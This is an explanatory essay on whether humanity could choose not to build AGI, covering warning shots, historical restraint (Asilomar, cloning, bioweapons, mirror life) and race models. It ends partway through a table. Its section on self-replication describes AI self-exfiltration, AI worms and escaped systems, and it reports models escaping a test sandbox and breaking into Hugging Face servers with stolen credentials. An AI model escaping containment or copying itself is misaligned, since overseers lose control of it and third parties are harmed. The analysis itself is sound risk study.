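# Could humanity choose not to build highly general AI, and would warning signs come first?

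## What would it mean to choose not to build general AI, and what counts as a warning?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as translating, planning or proving theorems. For decades nearly every AI program did one job. The large language models of the 2020s, which learn from large amounts of text and other data, work across many subjects, and several companies are trying to build systems that could do almost any mental work a person can. Some researchers fear that such systems would escape human control and cause human extinction. Others think the danger is small, or that the gains in science and medicine justify a good deal of risk.

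That disagreement raises two questions. Could companies and governments choose not to build AI of this kind? And would accidents happen first that were frightening enough to prompt that choice but small enough to survive? The questions are linked because many people want more evidence before they support a halt, according to a 2026 essay, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*. Whether they can safely wait depends on whether that evidence would come before a disaster too large to survive.

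### Highly general AI and superintelligence

Highly general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. People often blur the two ideas. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), the science journalist George Musser treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator has superhuman ability, but only in a narrow area. The first large language models were barely articulate, yet people could ask them to try almost anything. Because of that generality, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. Joscha Bach, who took up the idea of AGI long before the companies did, disagrees. He says a truly intelligent system would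 not need to take in the whole internet first.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring an AI system to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Testers give the system the kinds of test that psychologists give people and combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. The system must match people in every ability tested, so one deep gap, such as poor long-term memory, is enough to fail it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares such definitions, points out that the tests leave out acting on one's own initiative and that the definition doesn't settle whether good answers to prompts would suffice. This ambiguity matters because many of the feared accidents involve AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks by taking actions on computers over many steps.

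In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists.

By late 2026, frontier models, the most capable at a given time, were far better than nearly everyone at some kinds of work and worse than an ordinary employee at others. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years, though people still set the research agenda, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported. Models did less well at office work. The research group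 Epoch AI gave them its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Models also make mistakes on easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got a whole group right, on four tries at each question, only 86% of the time. Across all 18 models in the study, most errors were in visual perception. If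 AGI means a system that can do nearly all intellectual work, nobody has shown that a publicly released model qualifies, and the choice of whether to build one is still open.

### Degrees of restraint

Restraint is any deliberate decision to slow, limit, pause or give up a technology that could be developed. A project that ends for lack of money or know-how does not count. These measures differ enough that a person can sensibly favour one and oppose the rest.

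The mildest option is slower development, in which work continues but with added tests, reviews or waiting periods. A company can do this alone if it accepts that rivals may gain ground, and a state can require it of every company within its borders. In June 2026 US President Donald Trump signed an order creating a framework for the federal government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. This delays only the release, since a company can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one.

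A conditional pause is one whose start or end depends on a condition. Developers might stop if a dangerous ability appears, or resume only once they can show that the next model is safe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, outlines a "Halt" that might begin when evidence emerges that an AI system poses an acute risk of catastrophe. A pause with such a trigger depends on warnings more than any other form of restraint does, because it cannot begin until someone recognises the trigger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, calls for frontier development to halt now, without waiting for a trigger. A company can pause its own work and a state can pause its own industry, but neither can pause a competitor abroad.

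A cap on capability lets people keep and use AI up to some level and forbids anything beyond it. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called for something close to this in July 2026 when he urged that models get no smarter, and he added that it would probably take global collaboration. A cap needs a limit that inspectors can measure. Because there is no accepted test for AGI, its drafters would have to use a proxy such as compute, the processing power used to train or run AI.

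Permanent abandonment means that nobody ever builds AGI. Every country able to build it would have to agree, and each later government would have to renew that choice. A ban would also come too late for open-weight models that had already been published, because nobody can recall a model once anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

Humanity may therefore be able to choose a two-month delay at one company but not a worldwide ban on AGI that lasts a century. Whether either would be a good idea is a separate question. While a pause lasts, outside observers may be unable to tell whether it is preventing a catastrophe or delaying a cure.

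### Relinquishment, copying and self-improvement

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early call to give up such technologies in advance. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, he singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Much of his case rested on the risk that engineered organisms or robots could copy themselves until nobody could stop them, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also feared that small groups could use these technologies without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

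An AI system self-replicates when it copies itself to another machine and runs there. To do this, it needs the file of parameters produced by training, access to another machine with enough compute, and a way to start the copy and keep it running. If the model is open-weight, the file is already public. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, the system would have to smuggle the file out, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The copy is no more capable than the original. An AI worm is self-spreading software that uses an AI model to decide how to reach each new machine.

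Self-improvement is AI doing the work that makes AI more capable, such as writing training code, designing experiments and judging their results. The outcome is normally a new model that a company chooses to train in its own data centres, so self-improvement doesn't require any AI to move outside them.

The phrase "self-improving networks" conflates AI that improves itself with AI that copies itself, partly because "network" has two meanings. The network that improves is a neural network, the mathematical structure inside a model, while a worm spreads through a network of connected computers. A system could copy itself to ten thousand machines without becoming more capable, and a company could hand nearly all its research to AI without a single copy escaping.

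Different people would also notice the warning signs of self-replication and self-improvement. Unauthorised copies turn up on machines whose owners never agreed to host them, so an outside security team may find them, and the first response is to delete the copies and fix the vulnerability. Signs of self-improvement appear in a developer's internal records, which outsiders see only if the developer publishes them or lets inspectors in, and the response would have to be some limit on research. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists them as separate events: AI research that no longer directly involves people, an AI system that people catch copying out its parameters, and an escaped system that supports itself with its own money and compute. In the worst case, an escaped system uses stolen compute to build a better successor. It would need both abilities to do this, and demonstrating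 one does not establish that it has the other.

### Warning signs, near misses and warning shots

The modern debate about AI warnings began in October 2017, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He drew on experiments in which people in a room filling with smoke tended to stay put if those around them did nothing. A fire alarm creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs*, 2023). Yudkowsky argued that there would be no such alarm for AGI. Two years later Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term "warning shot" to the field's literature, according to AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*. Writers have since used "fire alarm" and "warning shot" loosely, sometimes as synonyms.

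A warning sign is the widest category, covering any event that raises concern about a catastrophic risk, even if the event does no harm. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry would count even an exceptionally persuasive book. A warning sign does not have to point to the right danger. One example from AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for lessons about AI, is the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which became public in 1997. The cloning hurt nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops, but it was one of the events behind a steep rise in European opposition to them.

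A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did little or none. In spring 2026 the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified what was on board. Ruberry (2026) recounts in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* that a source told CNN the episode "almost started a war". The danger came from people nearly acting on the chatbot's mistake, not from an AI system escaping or pursuing aims of its own. The public could learn nothing from the episode until the story came out in September, which shows why a near miss is not the same as a warning.

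Much of the dispute is over what "warning shot" means. AISafety.info describes a broad definition that covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern. Some people reserve the term for events with disastrous consequences such as mass death. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* (March 2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo set a different and very demanding bar. The event had to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people (such as officials and AI researchers) who were then sceptical or dismissive of the danger.

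In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that occurred while it was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The models got out of an isolated environment onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Soares called it a warning shot. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, noted that the same abilities help defenders, and that a story about dangerous models helps a company that needs investors. The incident counts as a warning under the broad definition, but not under the one that requires a disaster, because nobody died. Kokotajlo's definition requires most sceptics to change their minds, and reactions like Thickstun's give no sign that they did.

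Warning shots have already happened on the broad reading, but may never happen on Kokotajlo's. One person who replied to him illustrated this with COVID-19, which killed millions but would probably fail the same bar as a warning about extinction from pandemics. The same person expected plenty of lesser failures that would make clear to most people that AI had a serious problem. A series of such failures might also persuade a majority even if no single one could.

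The definitions also differ on whether a warning shot must change minds. If it must, the only uncertainty is whether one will occur. If any worrying incident counts, one will almost certainly occur, and the uncertainty is whether anyone will act. Two people using different definitions can therefore agree on every forecast and still seem to contradict each other. A definition between these extremes, an incident alarming enough to change many minds while there is still time to act, leaves both questions open. Whether the Hugging Face break-in meets this definition depends on what people did afterwards.

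### From a warning to a decision

A warning can prevent disaster only if it occurs, people recognise it as a warning, it persuades decision-makers to act, and it comes early enough for them to do so.

Whether a warning occurs depends partly on luck and on how AI systems behave, and researchers disagree sharply about whether one will occur. But people also have some control over it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether researchers could set up controlled scenarios convincing enough to serve as warnings, so that nobody has to wait for an accident.

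Harm alone does not make people recognize an event as a warning. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack left little lasting impression outside the security profession. A 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never touched the pipeline's controls, yet it led to queues at petrol stations and a White House response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes both attacks and concludes that disruption to daily life gets more attention than technical severity. An event also has to be sudden and surprising, or people gradually get used to it. And they have to connect it with AI, which would be hard if, for example, someone used a chatbot to help design a virus and the virus looked natural.

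Decision-makers may recognise a warning and still conclude that they need more AI. After an AI-assisted pandemic, governments might well spend heavily on AI for vaccines. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, they might buy AI for defence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the race to AGI, gives a reason to expect this. In its model, if coming second is worth almost nothing, a warning that raises everyone's estimate of the damage from a disaster barely changes the incentive to go first, and a developer that rates its own odds above its rival's may even speed up. On this account, a warning works only if it is severe enough to bring in new rules, such as liability for harm, that change what the winner gains. A workable rule also has to exist already, with people in a position to push for it. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, similarly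 concludes from past disasters that international action seems to depend on conditions that were in place before the crisis.

A warning is timely if it comes before the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a disastrous outcome. The harm itself may come later, so an event can happen before anyone is hurt and still be too late. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers early warnings because the systems involved are easier to control and researchers have longer to respond. He adds that attention does not guarantee a solution if the technical problem is hard.

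The chance that a warning succeeds is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded, so it cannot exceed the chance at the weakest step. Strengthening one step can also weaken another. A worse event is easier to recognise and harder to dismiss, but it is also more likely to come late or to cripple the people who must respond. For example, a severe pandemic could occupy every government for two years while the training of new models continued almost as before.

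## Has humanity ever turned down a technology it could have had?

Some people who work on AI think that nobody has a real choice about it, because any technology useful enough to build will get built. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes this argument in an essay called "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, disputes it in *Technocalvinism* and argues that people can influence which technologies arrive first. We can partly test Mechanize's view against history. If it is right, there should be few or no cases of people giving up a technology they wanted and could have had.

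### How common restraint is

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, set out many possible cases of technologies being turned down in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). His working list held about 160 when he described it online, though he cautioned that many needed much more investigation. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust". Edward Teller, a physicist who helped design the hydrogen bomb, wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

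The list also includes delays that don't count as restraint because nobody chose them. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the US to a view of petrol cars as more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time explain it at least as well.

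Even so, Maas suspects that he has undercounted. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while a cancelled project gets little attention, if anyone kept a public record of it. Historians may also misread the cases they do find. When a state drops a weapon because of the risk or on moral grounds, later observers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been workable.

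He concedes that some projects ended because officials thought them unworkable or too expensive, and others because of infighting or diplomatic haggling. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases", so the figure of 160 is not a count of cautious decisions. The cases do refute the claim that every promising technology gets built. But they can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop.

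In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2022) gives a narrower list, of valuable technologies that seem to have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Another is vaccines against strep A, an infection that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. She points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

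Many of these examples are local. Some countries banned fracking or genetically modified crops while others went ahead, and the technologies kept improving. Cases where scientists or governments tried to hold back a technology everywhere are more useful.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxin genes or resistance to antibiotics, and on splicing in DNA from animal viruses.

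No law backed the request. It relied on a small field in which most of the people able to do the experiments knew one another and depended on public grants. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Precautions could include using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty that would restrict some AI research, notes that the guidelines still prohibited cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA containing toxin genes.

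By all accounts, researchers kept to the moratorium. They also followed the guidelines fairly well, though the guidelines did not bind private companies, and in 1977 a team in San Francisco used a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. As the feared accidents did not happen, the NIH relaxed the rules, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by recombinant bacteria. Biologists gave up about seven months of certain experiments, and the guidelines made their work harder for some years afterward. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a conditional pause but a poor one for permanent abandonment.

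### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

After Dolly the sheep, cloning a person looked like the next step. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* describes how *Wired* told its readers between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was coming and that they should get used to it. In one of its essays, Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, called the fear of clones a form of racism.

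Within two weeks of the announcement of the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and dozens of countries went on to ban the practice. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005, with 34 countries voting no. Enforcement fell to national law, fertility regulators and the medical profession. A group called Clonaid claimed in 2002 that it had cloned a baby, but it never produced any evidence. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so primate biology probably doesn't make human cloning impossible. But the method often fails (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts) and few people want a clone of themselves, so the bans have faced little pressure.

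Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants will inherit, has more obvious attractions, since parents might use it to avoid passing on a disease. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue the genetic manipulation of people, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. In 2015, the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, accepted gene editing to prevent, diagnose or treat disease but opposed heritable changes (UN News, 2015). Many countries already prohibited such changes.

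In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. His university said it had not known about the work. Several scientists abroad had known something about his plans but had not raised concerns publicly. A third child from the project was born the next year. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

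The rules therefore punished the breach but did not prevent it. A small team with the ordinary skills of a fertility clinic could do the work, and the world found out after the birth. That rate of failure is tolerable for gene editing, because one reckless scientist affects a few children, but it might not be for AI. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that the risk from most earlier technologies grew with how much people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a norm against building such systems would be too weak even if almost everyone obeyed it.

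### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Nearly every country has joined. But the treaty has no inspectors, and a state that suspects another of cheating can do little more than complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

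American officials did not think they were giving up much when they renounced biological weapons. Germs act slowly, the wind can carry them back to the attacker, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. It also stood to gain if poorer countries never saw biological weapons as a cheap alternative to nuclear ones.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker, employed tens of thousands of people, and the wider programme turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but no proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The cheating lasted most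 of two decades, partly because some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating as well.

AI Impacts gives this programme as its best example of a government secretly doing something most people consider unethical. The treaty restrained countries that had little interest in the weapons but did not stop a superpower that wanted them. It still left a strong norm, and no government now openly defends having a biological arsenal. Whether inspectors could detect a comparable AI project is a separate technical question.

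### Mirror-image bacteria

The most recent case is the mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. Its amino acids, for instance, are nearly all left-handed. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria might fail to recognise it, and most antibiotics would not work. It could infect people, animals and crops, and spread through the environment like an invasive species.

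Scientists had warned of the danger as early as 1992, but the work went on (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totalling nearly $4 million, towards designing and building mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Then, in December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*. They urged that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than it appeared. Some of the signatories had helped lead the effort to make them. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names two biochemists who changed their minds, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, and notes that recipients of the 2019 grants also signed.

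A German government committee on biological safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that meetings at Asilomar and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris won the backing of hundreds of scientists, officials and others. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. In July 2026 Ireland knew of no active project.

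So far the restraint rests almost entirely on scientists' own decisions. Cuéllar and colleagues want funders to promise not to pay for such work, because a project with $500 million to $1 billion might succeed in under ten years. They also want binding policies, but nobody has settled what those should prohibit. Mirror-image molecules are harmless by comparison and could be used in long-lasting drugs, but some scientists would forbid the mirror ribosome, the cell machinery that would build mirror proteins. Meanwhile, the necessary parts are accumulating, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. In Think Global Health, signatories of the warning argue that self-restraint is not enough, because it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined bad actor once the technology works.

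Two years is too short to judge the result. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, from the research institute RAND, estimated that mirror life was 10 to 30 years away, so even a scientist who ignored the warning could not have built it yet. But several people had won public money for a line of research and abandoned it because of an argument about risk.

### Restraint without an accident

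The biologists of 1974 acted before recombinant DNA had hurt anyone, and the mirror-life scientists acted before any mirror organism existed. Cloning bans also came before any attempt had harmed a child, though Dolly's birth had frightened the public. The prohibitions on heritable editing predated He Jiankui's experiment, and China's criminal penalty followed it. The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception because it came after biological weapons had already done harm. Japanese forces had spread plague among Chinese civilians during the Second World War, and in 1968 a nerve-gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep, which turned many Americans against both chemical and biological weapons.

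A warning shot is therefore not always necessary. At Asilomar and with mirror bacteria, the people who understood the work best raised the alarm, and few of their colleagues had much to lose by agreeing. AI Impacts finds that scientists have the most influence over a technology when it is young. For years climate scientists treated research on geoengineering, such as dimming sunlight to cool the planet, as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI researchers would find it harder to impose a taboo, because many have built careers on the technology and they disagree about how dangerous it is.

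### Whether people gave up anything they wanted

A sceptic can accept this history and reply that most of these technologies were of little use to the people who gave them up. Nixon gave up biological weapons when he already had nuclear ones. Hardly anyone wants a clone. WHO sees few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition. Cuéllar and colleagues similarly argue that mirror bacteria should be easier to prevent than nuclear weapons, because the bomb already existed when experts raised the alarm and it gave its owners a strategic advantage. On this view, restraint is easy when people have little to gain, and it would be harder with AI because nearly everyone is tempted by it.

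Maas answers that the abandoned technologies often look useless only in hindsight. Governments once thought several of them strategically promising, and many people expected them to arrive regardless. The United States had a working weather-control programme during the Vietnam War, and Maas credits treaties with ending such efforts. The abandoned nuclear programmes are even harder for the sceptic to explain, since nobody doubts that the bomb works. However, some of the states that gave up those programmes could rely on an ally's bombs, and nine countries have their own. Limiting the bomb to nine countries is an achievement in arms control, but it would not reassure someone who thinks that one AGI project could kill everybody.

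AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* tries to measure the temptation in three cases the group had investigated: civil nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. It estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and might cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year, yet opposition from scientists and campaigners has held up even small experiments. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but no one tested a COVID-19 vaccine this way until several had been approved after ordinary trials. Ethics boards have good reason to refuse these trials, because they take the blame if one goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well.

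These sums are far too large to call the technologies useless. But AI Impacts acknowledges a weakness in its evidence: the benefits would have gone to society at large. A drug company would not necessarily have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier, and nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate. A sceptic can therefore still make a narrower claim, that people rarely turn down great wealth or power they could have kept for themselves. None of the four cases refutes that claim, and the Soviet programme supports it.

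### How AI compares

Five features help explain why restraint held in some of these cases and failed in others. The table gives a rough judgement of each feature at the time of the decision.

| Technology | Economic value | Military value | Capable actors | Visibility of the work | Safe substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away | Possible | Few laboratories | High among colleagues | The same work under containment |
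| Cloning and heritable editing | Small or uncertain | Very little | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until a birth | Embryo screening, for many diseases |
| Biological weapons | None | Disputed | Many states | Low | Other weapons |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Little, since they could infect the user's own side | None yet | Uncertain | Chemical synthesis of mirror molecules |
| Highly general AI | Very large | Large, if people can control it | Few at the frontier | High for data centres, low for what they compute | Narrow AI, in part |

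AI differs most in its economic value. A mirror bacterium would earn nothing until someone finished it, and probably not much afterwards. Maas lists several features that helped people give up earlier technologies, including a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next. AI Impacts also expects that AI's makers will find it easier to capture its value than the makers of geoengineering or nuclear power would, so the sceptic's narrower claim applies fully to AI.

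The military value of advanced AI depends on whether governments believe they could control it. An army can use AI to find targets, write code and break into networks, so a state that fears falling behind has an obvious reason to build more of it. But if a superintelligence would escape its owners, it would be no better as a weapon than a germ that infects one's own soldiers. Grace argues that an AI system likely to destroy the world is worthless to its makers, and that there is no deep economic incentive to build it. People might still build it by mistake, and a general who thinks the danger is exaggerated would see it as a decisive weapon. Much therefore depends on whether governments come to agree about the risk.

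Training a frontier model currently takes so much compute that only a few companies can do it, which makes restraint easier. By contrast, a great many clinics could have attempted what He Jiankui did. This advantage may not last once someone trains a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that such a model might run on small clusters of chips, which governments would then have to find and monitor, and judges that it would be far easier never to train one. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues more generally that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than it can stop an existing one from spreading, because later builders can copy a design they know works.

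A large data centre is hard to hide, but its purpose is not obvious from outside. AI Impacts notes that anyone can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, while a company training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Biology presents a similar difficulty, because the materials and skills needed to create mirror life exist all over the world, as RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* points out. It concludes that lasting prevention needs openness and the cooperation of rivals, especially China. The biologists of 1974 could trust one another partly because they shared their results, whereas AI companies keep much of their research secret.

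Giving up a technology is much easier when there is a safe substitute. The Asilomar rules let biologists do most of the same experiments in safer conditions, and chemists can already make mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a narrower system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would let people keep using narrow AI in biology and medicine during a moratorium, and *The Closing Window* would let them keep running today's models. Patients might still get many of the promised medical advances, but a company such as Mechanize, which hopes to automate every job, would lose most of what it wants.

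## Why do developers keep building, and can the race be stopped?

A company that sold highly general AI could earn more than any business has before, because its product would compete for work that earns a large share of the world's wages. Many people who work on AI also expect it to do great good. Others would prefer to slow down but believe a less careful rival would keep going.

### What people lose by waiting

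In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who became famous for warning about superintelligence, makes a detailed case for building it. Critics often compare the project to Russian roulette, whereas he compares it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. It might also help people prevent wars and pandemics, so not building it is also risky.

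His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. He also assumes that with it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

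Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying in the next year. On his assumptions, if a launch today had a 20% chance of killing everyone, another year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut that risk by about two percentage points. In his model, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety research progresses quickly, because the risk soon falls, and also if research barely progresses, because waiting gains little. Never launching is the best choice only if the risk is extreme and research makes almost no progress.

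He favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it widely, because researchers can learn more from a finished system than from its predecessors. Safety tests would help decide when to end the pause. But the tests he models can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they are useful only if decision-makers will act on a bad result.

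The argument counts only the interests of people now alive. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he warned that working out the best timing overall would mean considering other important factors. A person who also cares about future generations may accept a long delay for a small reduction in the chance of extinction. Interests differ among the living too, since an elderly cancer patient has more to gain from haste than a healthy child. Bostrom also accepts that the best launch date could be considerably later if effective anti-ageing treatments arrived without AGI, so people who would allow narrow AI in medicine during a moratorium have a partial answer to him.

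He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to armies. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when it ended. These objections apply to badly designed pauses, but supporters of restraint can't assume that governments would design a good one.

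### The less careful rival

A developer could reject Bostrom's argument and still build AGI, reasoning that if somebody is going to create it anyway, the world may be safer if the most cautious company gets there first. But every company can believe it is the most cautious. In a 2023 essay for Time, Katja Grace compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because they think someone clumsier might.

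*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this fear mathematically. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

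Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on the enmity between them, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others choose. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it wins.

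If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity and μ is the greatest ability a team could have. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, so teams take more care. More teams lead to less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so gives up less by making its own victory more dangerous.

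If every team can see everyone's ability, the most able team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care, the runner-up would benefit from cutting corners to overtake it. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

The table applies the model's formulas to a case where ability varies over the same range as safety (μ = 1).

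| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
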